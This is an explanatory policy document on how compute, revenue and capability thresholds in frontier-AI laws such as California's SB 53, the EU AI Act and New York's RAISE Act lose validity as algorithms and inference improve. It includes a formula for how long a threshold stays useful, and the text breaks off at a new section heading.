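# Designing policy criteria for safety-critical AI that stay valid as capabilities grow

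## What a policy criterion is and how growing capability makes it fail

A policy criterion is the test in a law or standard that decides which AI systems or developers the law covers, what they must do, and when a duty begins. These tests matter most for safety-critical AI, meaning AI whose failure or misuse can cause death, serious injury or large-scale damage. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have written several since 2023, and many use a fixed number, such as an amount of computation or a sum of revenue. The technology changes within months, so a criterion that separated dangerous systems from harmless ones when a legislature passed it can, a year or two later, cover many systems that pose no special danger and miss some that do.

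### Scope, content and trigger

A policy criterion sets a rule's scope (who must comply), content (what they must do) and trigger (the event or date that starts the duty). California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, sets all three.

SB 53 regulates developers of "frontier models", a term that usually means the most capable general-purpose models of their time but that each statute defines in its own way. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), SB 53 applies the term to broadly trained, adaptable models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, developers of such models with over $500 million in annual revenue must write, follow and publish a plan for managing catastrophic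 risks, while those that meet only the compute test must publish a lighter transparency report. That report isn't required until the model is released, even if the developer's staff already use it inside the company, a practice known as internal deployment.

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) divides a regulation's scope into what it covers, whom it covers, and where and when it applies. A rule with well-chosen duties may still apply to the wrong companies or take effect too late.

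Many criteria are thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anything that measures above a fixed value gets more scrutiny. Other fields of law use thresholds too. A US bank with $250 billion or more in assets faces extra supervision by the Federal Reserve, and an online platform with 45 million monthly users in the EU faces extra duties under the Digital Services Act.

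### Why criteria measure a stand-in for risk

No regulator can measure the risk of an AI model directly. Risk depends on who uses the model, for what purpose and behind which safeguards, and the worst harms may not have happened yet. Lawmakers therefore choose a measurable quantity that tends to rise with risk. For frontier models they have mostly chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, describes compute as a loose proxy for capability, which is itself a loose proxy for risk. The paper treats a compute threshold as a first filter, after which developers of the selected models must carry out much fuller risk assessments. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that a compute figure should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead, because compute is so far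 removed from risk.

The case for using training compute anyway is largely practical. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that compute correlates with capability, is quantifiable and is known early, and that outsiders can verify it. Measures more closely tied to harm tend to become available later. Bommasani and colleagues observe that a developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but can test the model only once it exists and can learn how many people depend on it only after release. This timing limits which duties a law can attach to a measure. For example, a rule on handling training data does little good if the developer learns only after release that the rule applied.

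Outside checking also matters for deciding which companies a rule covers. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York rule on AI that let companies decide this for themselves, and widespread "null compliance" followed.

A criterion stands in for a risk but never matches it exactly, so it is both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. Schuett defines over-inclusion as covering cases that need no regulation given the law's purpose, and under-inclusion as leaving out cases that do. A safety law that covers any machine "able to achieve goals in the world", a common way of defining AI, can lead to both. It would cover a game-playing program, though the program endangers nobody. It might leave out a self-driving car that cannot reliably identify pedestrians, because the car does not achieve its goal, even though the car is the system most in need of regulation.

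Schuett also asks that legal definitions be precise and flexible, two requirements that are hard to meet together. Existing definitions of AI are flexible enough that some have lasted for decades, but Schuett finds them highly vague. A precise threshold such as 10^26 lets anyone tell whether a given total exceeds it, but it doesn't adjust as the technology changes.

### Two families of safety-critical AI

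Some safety-critical AI is part of a product that the law already regulates, such as a car, an aircraft or a medical device. The AI's task in such a product is known. For example, an engineer can specify what a braking system must do and test whether it does it, and a regulator with long experience of brakes can judge the result.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts. The same frontier model may draft a letter, find a flaw in a bank's software or advise on a laboratory procedure, so its developer cannot list in advance everything a safety test should cover. So while criteria for products are based on intended use, criteria for frontier models tend to be based on the resources used to develop the model, particular dangerous abilities or the company.

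The EU AI Act covers both families, and drafters have had trouble with the boundary between them. A June 2026 statement from the Council of the EU, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes amendments for products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, whose own safety laws may contain AI requirements similar to those of the Act. Where those laws overlap with the Act, the European Commission can now limit how far the Act applies. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission may add AI requirements to machinery law instead.

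### The laws that recur

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and it applies separate "high-risk" rules to AI in certain uses and products. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI embedded in products.

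California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish information about their models and safety practices, with heavier duties for companies above the revenue line.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses the same two thresholds as California's law, 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that an earlier version identified large developers by compute. Legislators replaced that test with revenue before the law applied to anyone.

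Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028.

### How capability can grow without crossing the line

To train a model, a developer runs it over a large body of data and adjusts its internal numbers step by step to improve its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The Californian figure, 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros), is ten times the European one. Training compute is a fair guide to capability as long as more capable models need more of it, but several developments weaken that relation.

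Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed to reach a given capability. Suppose a dangerous ability requires 10^26 FLOP today and better methods halve that requirement each year. After two years, a developer can train a model with the same ability using 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. This is a quarter of California's threshold, so the statute doesn't cover the model even though it is just as dangerous.

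Inference compute is the computation a finished model uses each time it runs. Developers increasingly let models generate many intermediate steps before answering, and Bengio and colleagues report particularly large gains from this on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. SB 53's 10^26 threshold counts training computation, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It does not count inference compute, so a customer could use a hundred times more computation to run the model without changing the total.

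In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, and the smaller model acquires much of the larger one's ability with far less computation. If the large model took 10^26 FLOP and the small one 10^24, a regulator must decide whether the small model's total includes the computation that went into its training data. Bommasani and colleagues list distillation and the use of AI-generated training data among the practices that make compute hard to account for.

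All of this produces under-inclusion, but falling costs can also produce over-inclusion. As chips become cheaper, more companies can afford 10^26 FLOP, and a threshold that once covered only a handful of the world's strongest models begins to cover ordinary ones. Raising the threshold would correct the over-inclusion but worsen the under-inclusion, which is one reason Bommasani and colleagues want lawmakers to be able to replace the metric as well as the value.

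### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Scholars of technology described the general difficulty long before compute thresholds existed. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, describes what is now called the pacing problem, in which technology develops at an accelerating rate while legislatures, regulators and courts are, if anything, slowing down. As a result, Marchant argues, some problems fall under increasingly outdated rules and others have no meaningful oversight.

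One of Marchant's examples, which Andrew Askland summarises in the introduction to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), closely resembles the compute thresholds. The US Congress tied a set of air-quality requirements to the ozone standard and made no allowance for a change in that standard, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update it periodically. Once the agency did so, applying the unaltered requirements would have led to absurd results. Congress could have avoided this mistake without forecasting new technology.

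David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a different difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can still steer it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, industries and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018).

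That essay treats the dilemma as little more than a restatement of the pacing problem, but the two call for different remedies. A faster legislature would ease the pacing problem but not Collingridge's dilemma, because acting sooner also means acting with less knowledge. Genus and Stirling (2018) explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that Collingridge's own answer was to prefer decisions that people can later correct and to keep several technical options open, so that mistakes do less harm. Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem for AI as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

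Neither difficulty makes control impossible. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, reviews some forty years of regulation and finds that industrial countries controlled many risks well. Air pollution was manageable because the harm came from known substances, even when the machines emitting them were new. Failures in civil aviation and nuclear power were less predictable, but a fairly small number of competent operators could build in several layers of protection. Control often came late. For example, millions of dirty cars were on the road before anyone began to clean them up. The article counts late control as a success only where no sudden or irreversible damage occurs in the meantime.

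It also lists risks from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among those that have proved hardest to manage. Frontier models fit that description far better than aircraft do. AI in a vehicle or medical device starts with some of the advantages that aviation had, including a defined task and an established regulator.

### Regulation as one of the causes

Both classic statements treat technology as developing on its own while law tries to catch up or intervene in time. But developers respond to the rules they face and to the absence of rules. Bommasani and colleagues cite the early internet as an example. Its designers wrote the basic protocols for a small community of users who trusted one another, and researchers were warning about weak computer security by the 1970s. In 1988, a program by a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, spread to between 5 and 10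 percent of connected machines within a day. A court convicted Morris, but policymakers did not require structural changes, and the insecure design became the foundation of a commercial network.

The lack of a rule left a design in place. We cannot tell from this case what engineers would have built under a security requirement. Bommasani and colleagues also acknowledge that frontier AI differs from the internet, partly because developers have more control over how they deploy it.

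*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues from complex systems theory that existing rules similarly lead companies to design around legal categories, for instance by splitting a system into parts that each escape the "high-risk" label. A developer could also avoid a compute threshold by stopping training just below it or by moving spending from training to inference.

These arguments lead to a broader claim that every rule, and every decision not to make one, changes what developers build. This claim needs evidence from actual laws. If it is true, a lawmaker cannot judge how long a 10^26 threshold will last by extrapolating current technology trends, because the threshold itself may change those trends. If developers would build much the same models with or without the threshold, extrapolation is enough.

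## Estimating how long a criterion will last

Suppose for now that developers would build the same models with or without a compute threshold. How long the threshold stays useful can then be estimated with a short formula from the growth rates of a few quantities, but those rates are hard to determine. Published estimates of the most important one, the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given capability, range from 3-fold to 60-fold.

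### Training runs, prices and task lengths

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026). Over the same period, computation per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year and investment in hardware by a factor of about 2.5. Growth in training compute may have slowed. In early 2026, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research group Epoch AI, noted that capabilities had improved over the preceding year "without much training compute growth".

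Spending on compute has not slowed. *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's running list of findings, estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. But this spending also covers running models for customers, so it doesn't directly measure the largest training run.

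The price of a given level of performance is easier to observe. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks (standard tests) in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The cost falls about 75-fold a year when a score is new, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Epoch AI's earlier *LLM inference price trends* estimated declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. Prices also reflect competition and profit margins, so they are a poor guide to how much compute a model took to train.

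*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by how long the tasks it can finish take people. METR pays skilled people to carry out tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, records how long they take, and has models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the human time. A model's "time horizon" is the human time at which the curve gives it a 50 percent chance of success. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage, so a model with a two-hour horizon may work for only a few minutes.

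This horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Recent growth is faster. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a commentary on that update, puts it at about tenfold a year since 2024, compared with about 3.3-fold a year on the older trend. METR had human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it also warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. The best models have begun to exceed the range the test can measure reliably. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). A criterion written as a score on a particular test would therefore become outdated too.

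### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ so widely

How long a compute threshold lasts depends most on the rate of algorithmic progress. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

Much of the gap arises because the two figures measure different things. The estimate of 3 comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which examined models released between 2012 and 2023 and covers only pre-training, the long first phase of training. The estimate of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works. It covers 2023 to 2025 and includes the later phases of training, which have produced many recent gains.

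Scher also measured "catch-up", meaning how quickly other developers reduce the compute needed to reach a capability once someone has shown it to be possible. For each of a series of benchmark scores, Scher selected the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them. The weighted average of the slopes is about a 60-fold reduction in compute a year, and the median is 16-fold. Scher expected a 20-fold reduction the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

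The slopes for individual scores ranged from about 2-fold to nearly 30,000-fold a year. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic saw this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable and suspected that two models trained with unusually wasteful methods had driven the result. When Scher removed both models, the average was still 44-fold and the median did not change. The critic withdrew the objection about the two models but not the one about the spread, and agreed that 3-fold is too low for catch-up progress.

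A regulator who sets a compute threshold needs to know the catch-up rate, which is how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability falls, because the threshold fails as soon as any developer can reach the dangerous capability with less compute. That favours estimates well above 3-fold a year. Epoch AI's best guess is about 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

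The intervals are wide because developers often do not disclose training compute, so researchers may have only a handful of models at each level of capability. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that rate would compound to a saving of 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, in a year. Epoch AI reports a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 64 for the 3-fold estimate, which includes even the highest headline figure.

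Researchers also cannot observe algorithmic progress directly. They credit better methods with any gain in capability that growth in compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that economists estimate productivity in much the same way, from the growth that labour and capital do not explain. The unexplained gain in capability includes the effects of whatever else improved. Epoch AI thinks much of it comes from better training data, and some may come from developers tuning their models to do well on benchmarks.

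Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. In figures Epoch AI quotes from the paper, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. The paper attributes close to 90 percent of efficiency gains up to 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to innovations that work better at larger scale. Its experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, far below any legal threshold. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) argues that such innovations distort estimates less if developers measure progress every few months, which Davidson guesses they do. Drafters would do better to use estimates from models trained near the proposed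 threshold, since progress among small models may be much slower.

### The lifetime of a compute threshold

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model that took C operations to train, and the law's threshold T is lower than C. If the compute needed falls by a factor g each year, then after t years the capability needs C/g^t operations. The threshold stops catching it when C/g^t equals T. Solving for t gives

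t = ln(C/T) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table works this out for a capability that first needs 10^27 operations, with the thresholds in the Californian and European laws.

| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | Time until the capability fits below 10^26 | Time until it fits below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years |
| 20-fold | 9 months | 1.5 years |
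| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.1 years |

Cutting the threshold tenfold adds 2.1 years to the criterion's lifetime if g is 3, but only 7 months if g is 60. Faster progress therefore shortens the life of a high threshold and also reduces the benefit of lowering it. The drafter must also guess C, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous capability will take until a model has it. A guess that is ten times too high overstates the lifetime by as much as a tenfold cut in the threshold would add. If the capability turns out to need less compute than T from the start, the threshold never covers it.

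The formula leaves out inference compute. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models, which compute for longer before they answer, gained as much on some science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from roughly ten times more training compute. That gain would close the gap between 10^27 and 10^26. Distillation can also close it. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early small language model that kept 97 percent of a larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. With the same saving, a distilled copy of a 10^27 FLOP model would need only 3 × 10^25 FLOP, if the regulator does not count the compute used to train the original. Nobody has shown that savings this large apply to the capabilities that worry regulators. Scher's estimate of g already includes reasoning models and distilled models, so anyone who uses it should not subtract these gains again.

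g also changes over time, so the threshold lasts until the product of the yearly reductions reaches C/T. If the compute needed falls 3-fold in the first year and at a 10-fold annual rate in the second, a tenfold gap closes in about 1.5 years, rather than the 2.1 years implied by the first year's rate.

AI systems that do AI research could raise g. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with a fixed stock of computers and a fixed number of human researchers. This acceleration occurs in 49 percent of the paper's simulations. The rate of efficiency progress, which is g, accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether it occurs, more than all the other inputs together. But if many innovations help only in larger training runs, g could fall when developers stop enlarging their runs.

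Evidence suggests that limits on compute may not slow algorithmic progress enough to extend the life of a threshold by much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used to develop each. A cap as low as the training compute of GPT-2, a model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of them. These estimates leave out failed experiments, which papers rarely report, so the actual research used more compute.

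### When a fixed threshold catches too much

The same formula shows when a threshold is over-inclusive. If C is 10^27, T is 10^26 and g is 3, the capability needs about 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP after one year, so the law covers a model trained with 2 × 10^26 even though the model lacks the capability. After three years the capability needs only 3.7 × 10^25, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 has it but falls below the threshold. For a single danger, the threshold is over-inclusive first and under-inclusive later. A threshold used for several dangers can be over-inclusive for some and under-inclusive for others at the same time, because each danger has its own C.

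As training runs grow, more models join the over-included group. If a developer's models now take R operations to train and that figure grows h-fold a year, they will reach a threshold of T operations in ln(T/R)/ln(h) years. A developer now at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP would reach California's threshold in one year at fourfold annual growth, or in 18 months at 2.5-fold growth. Quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown at about the lower rate since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Even a developer at 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold, would reach it in 3.3 years at fourfold growth.

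How much this matters depends on the law's purpose. Because methods improve, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2028 will probably be more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2025, so a law aimed at a fixed level of danger may have good reason to cover the 2028 model. If the law is instead aimed at the frontier, where unfamiliar capabilities appear first, regulators would devote more and more of their effort to models that are well behind it. California's revenue test limits the burden of covering such models.

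### Comparing the lifetime with the pace of legislation

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Over those 40 months, the compute needed for a fixed capability would fall about 39-fold if g is 3 and more than 2,000-fold if g is 10. The Act's high-risk rules for stand-alone systems have been postponed to December 2027, more than six and a half years after the proposal. American states have acted faster, though Illinois's audits start well over a year after the law requiring them.

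California's SB 53 is already old enough for the choice of g to matter. A capability that needed 10^27 FLOP when Governor Newsom signed the law in September 2025 would need about 2.7 × 10^26 in early December 2026 if g is 3, which is still above the state's threshold. If g is 10, it would need 6.6 × 10^25, which is below that threshold. If g is 60, it would need about 8 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold as well.

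Legislatures can amend a law quickly when they are already working on it, as New York's did with the RAISE Act. But most statutes leave the agenda once they pass, so it would be unwise to count on quick amendments.

A drafter can also use the formula to work out how low a threshold must start to last until the next amendment. If the next amendment is A years away, the threshold must be C/g^A or lower. With C at 10^27 and two years between amendments, the limit is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP for a g of 3, which is close to California's threshold, and 10^25 for a g of 10, which is the European threshold. For a g of 60 it is 2.8 × 10^23, low enough to cover GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. So a fixed threshold can last two years under the slower growth estimates, but under the fastest one it would have to cover many harmless models from the start. Sarma and colleagues warn that even annual assessments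 will come too slowly to inform decisions if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s.

### Why deployment needs its own estimate

The lifetime formula gives the date at which a capability becomes available below a threshold. Harm also depends on how many people and programs use that capability. If a model gives dangerous medical advice once in a million conversations, a trial of 10,000 conversations would almost certainly miss the fault. With 700 million people each holding ten conversations a week, the fault would occur about 7,000 times a week. The risk of misuse also grows with the number of users, since a company can vet a few dozen biologists who work with a powerful model but not everyone with an account.

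In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems, and Epoch AI's essay put ChatGPT alone at probably close to a billion. Adoption exceeds half the population in some countries and probably remains below 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, so the same model can be at very different stages of deployment in two jurisdictions.

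The number of human users no longer reflects all deployment, because companies also run AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, installed capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Li's measure accounts for memory and communication between chips, which can limit an agent's speed more than arithmetic does. If growth continued at these rates, a legal duty triggered at ten times today's capacity would take effect in about 18 months by Li's measure and about 29 months by raw computing capacity. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion agents that could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models.

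Deployment can also expand suddenly. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train, but Barnett's *The Closing Window* notes that a single cluster of a few chips can run it afterwards. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. A company can count users and cut off access when it offers a model through its own service, but not once it has published the model for anyone to download. A criterion based on the number of users can then no longer be applied reliably.

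## Drawing the line by training compute or by size of developer

Legislators chose training compute for the first laws on frontier models largely because developers can estimate it in advance, but a compute threshold may stay useful for only a year or two. The main alternative is an entity-based criterion, which looks at characteristics of the developer, such as revenue or research spending, rather than at each model.

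### Why legislators chose compute

A developer can calculate most of a model's training compute before training. For a standard language model, pre-training compute is about six times the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The factor of six arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when the training software corrects the model. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. Reinforcement learning adds to the total and is harder to plan.

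Training cost also rises with compute. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million, while a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP therefore spares universities and most startups without an explicit exemption.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds two practical advantages of drawing the line by compute. Large training runs are detectable because they need buildings full of chips that draw a lot of power, and governments can restrict who gets the chips. Neither is possible with data or algorithms, which are easy to copy.

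Checking a developer's figure is harder in practice. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. Cloud companies hold billing records that would reveal a large run on their own machines, but not a run on a developer's private cluster or one split between several providers. Researchers have trained software to distinguish AI training from other computing work with 95 percent accuracy, but they have not systematically tested it against developers who disguise the work. Counters built into the chips would be harder to fool, but estimates that Ansari cites put them 18 months to 4 years from completion, with another four years before enough chips carry them.

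### Where the two numbers came from

The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report models trained with more than that. No model on the market exceeded it at the time, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). The order also required reports on computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. A cluster at that threshold, running at full speed, would perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days. So the order was meant to give the government early notice of the next generation of models, and did not set safety standards for existing ones.

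President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The think tank CSIS notes in *Toward a Federal Framework* that American legislators had by then taken up the order's compute threshold. California, New York and Illinois have since written it into law.

When negotiators agreed on the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, it was close to outside estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4, then the leading model. The EU threshold therefore started at the frontier, while the US threshold started above it.

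The two lines also have different legal effects. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. Training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has them. A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the European Commission can designate a model that falls below the line. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model by training compute and not by capabilities, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP is not a frontier model even if it matches the most advanced ones.

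The Center for Data Innovation sees no strong technical basis for either figure. Neither came from a finding that some danger begins at that amount of compute, and such a finding would be hard to make because the amount changes as methods improve.

### How many models the lines will cover

The 10^26 FLOP threshold was meant for a handful of systems. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to pass it, in February 2025. The Center for Data Innovation quotes Epoch AI's projection that roughly 30 notable models would exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

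In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast, with 90 percent confidence, 45 to 148 models above 10^26 FLOP and 103 to 306 above 10^25 by the end of 2028. They expected each year to add more models than the last. Steady growth between Epoch AI's two figures implies about 56 models above 10^26 in 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's range.

Both forecasts extrapolate growth in training compute, and that growth may have slowed. They also depend on outsiders' estimates of how much compute companies use, because the leading developers keep their totals secret. In December 2026 one of those developers revealed that outsiders' estimates had been too high.

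### What Anthropic disclosed

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". Some used far less, according to IT之家's Chinese news report on the post, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In a follow-up, relayed on LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), McCandlish explained that the totals include reinforcement learning and other training after the first phase.

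The post gives no total for any particular model, and "most" leaves room for exceptions. A reply to backslashN points out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. At least some models that advanced the frontier fall outside California's definition, but the post doesn't show that Anthropic's strongest model does.

Outsiders cannot check the claim, and it supports a lower legal threshold that Anthropic was already asking for. But there are good reasons to believe it. The company gave up a commercial secret, and McCandlish expects a lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

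California's threshold looks worse after this disclosure than it did under the lifetime formula. The earlier examples assumed that a dangerous capability first appears at 10^27 FLOP, but an efficient developer may reach one with less than 10^26 FLOP from the start.

A model below the training-compute threshold doesn't exempt Anthropic from SB 53, because a single model above it makes a company a frontier developer. But the law requires a transparency report only for new models above the threshold, so some of a covered company's most capable products may not need one.

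### How a capable model stays below the line

McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs grow little. Developers have several other ways to build a strong model with little training compute of their own, most of which start from an existing model.

Distillation is the best known of several methods that reuse the computation that went into an existing model. The Center for Data Innovation also lists pruning, which removes a finished model's less useful parameters, and quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer digits. In sparse upcycling, a developer copies parts of a trained model to make a larger one that uses only some of its parts for each token, and then trains it further. The first version of New York's RAISE Act expressly covered distilled models,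 but legislators removed that provision in March 2026 when they adopted California's definition.

Counting the reused computation would close some of the gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes it, and a second company trains it further with 5 × 10^25. Neither company uses 10^26 FLOP itself, but the finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 in total. SB 53 counts the original run together with later fine-tuning, so it can cover the finished model. To apply the rule, the second company needs to know how much compute the first company used, and developers rarely publish that figure.

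California's earlier bill SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, included a cost test. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, it would have covered a fine-tuned version of a regulated model if the fine-tuning passed a compute threshold set by a state agency and cost more than $10 million at average cloud prices. A cost test is easier for a company's accountants to apply, but it covers less as compute gets cheaper. At the 1.5-fold yearly improvement in computation per dollar, a fixed sum buys ten times as much compute after about 5.7 years. The test would cover fewer models of a given size each year, while better algorithms made smaller models more dangerous.

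Developers can get around a training-compute threshold by using more compute at inference, which requires no extra training. A model can reason for longer, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers in one pass but might need only 10^24 when the model makes heavy use of inference compute. This hundredfold reduction is illustrative, and the real figure will vary by task. Other companies can also turn a model of modest ability into a capable agent by adding software that gives it tools, memory and the ability to act repeatedly. They can do this after the developer has finished counting the model's training compute.

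### The gap on inference

*Beyond Training* compares how the EU AI Act, the revoked American order and the UK's voluntary code treat inference. All three attach duties to training compute but none to inference compute. The California, New York and Illinois laws, which Ansari's comparison does not include, also define a frontier model by its training.

Legislators would find it hard to repair this omission by adding a threshold for inference compute. A training run is one large project, usually by one company, and it ends on a known date. Inference is spread across huge numbers of small requests, many sent by software, and each customer decides how much computation to buy. The developer therefore cannot know the total before release. Measuring it afterwards would not help much, because a million people asking for recipes may use more computation than one person trying to hack into a power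 grid. Monitoring individual requests could distinguish these uses, but it intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring a training run does.

Some of the tools for such monitoring already exist. Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that 15 use technology already in commercial use. They work if the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited skill. None was adequate against a well-resourced state running the model itself, and they are even weaker for models that people download and run on their own computers.

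A legislator could instead require developers to test a model with as much inference compute as a determined customer might buy. The criterion would then depend on what the model can do, and training compute would at most determine which models need testing.

### Lowering the line

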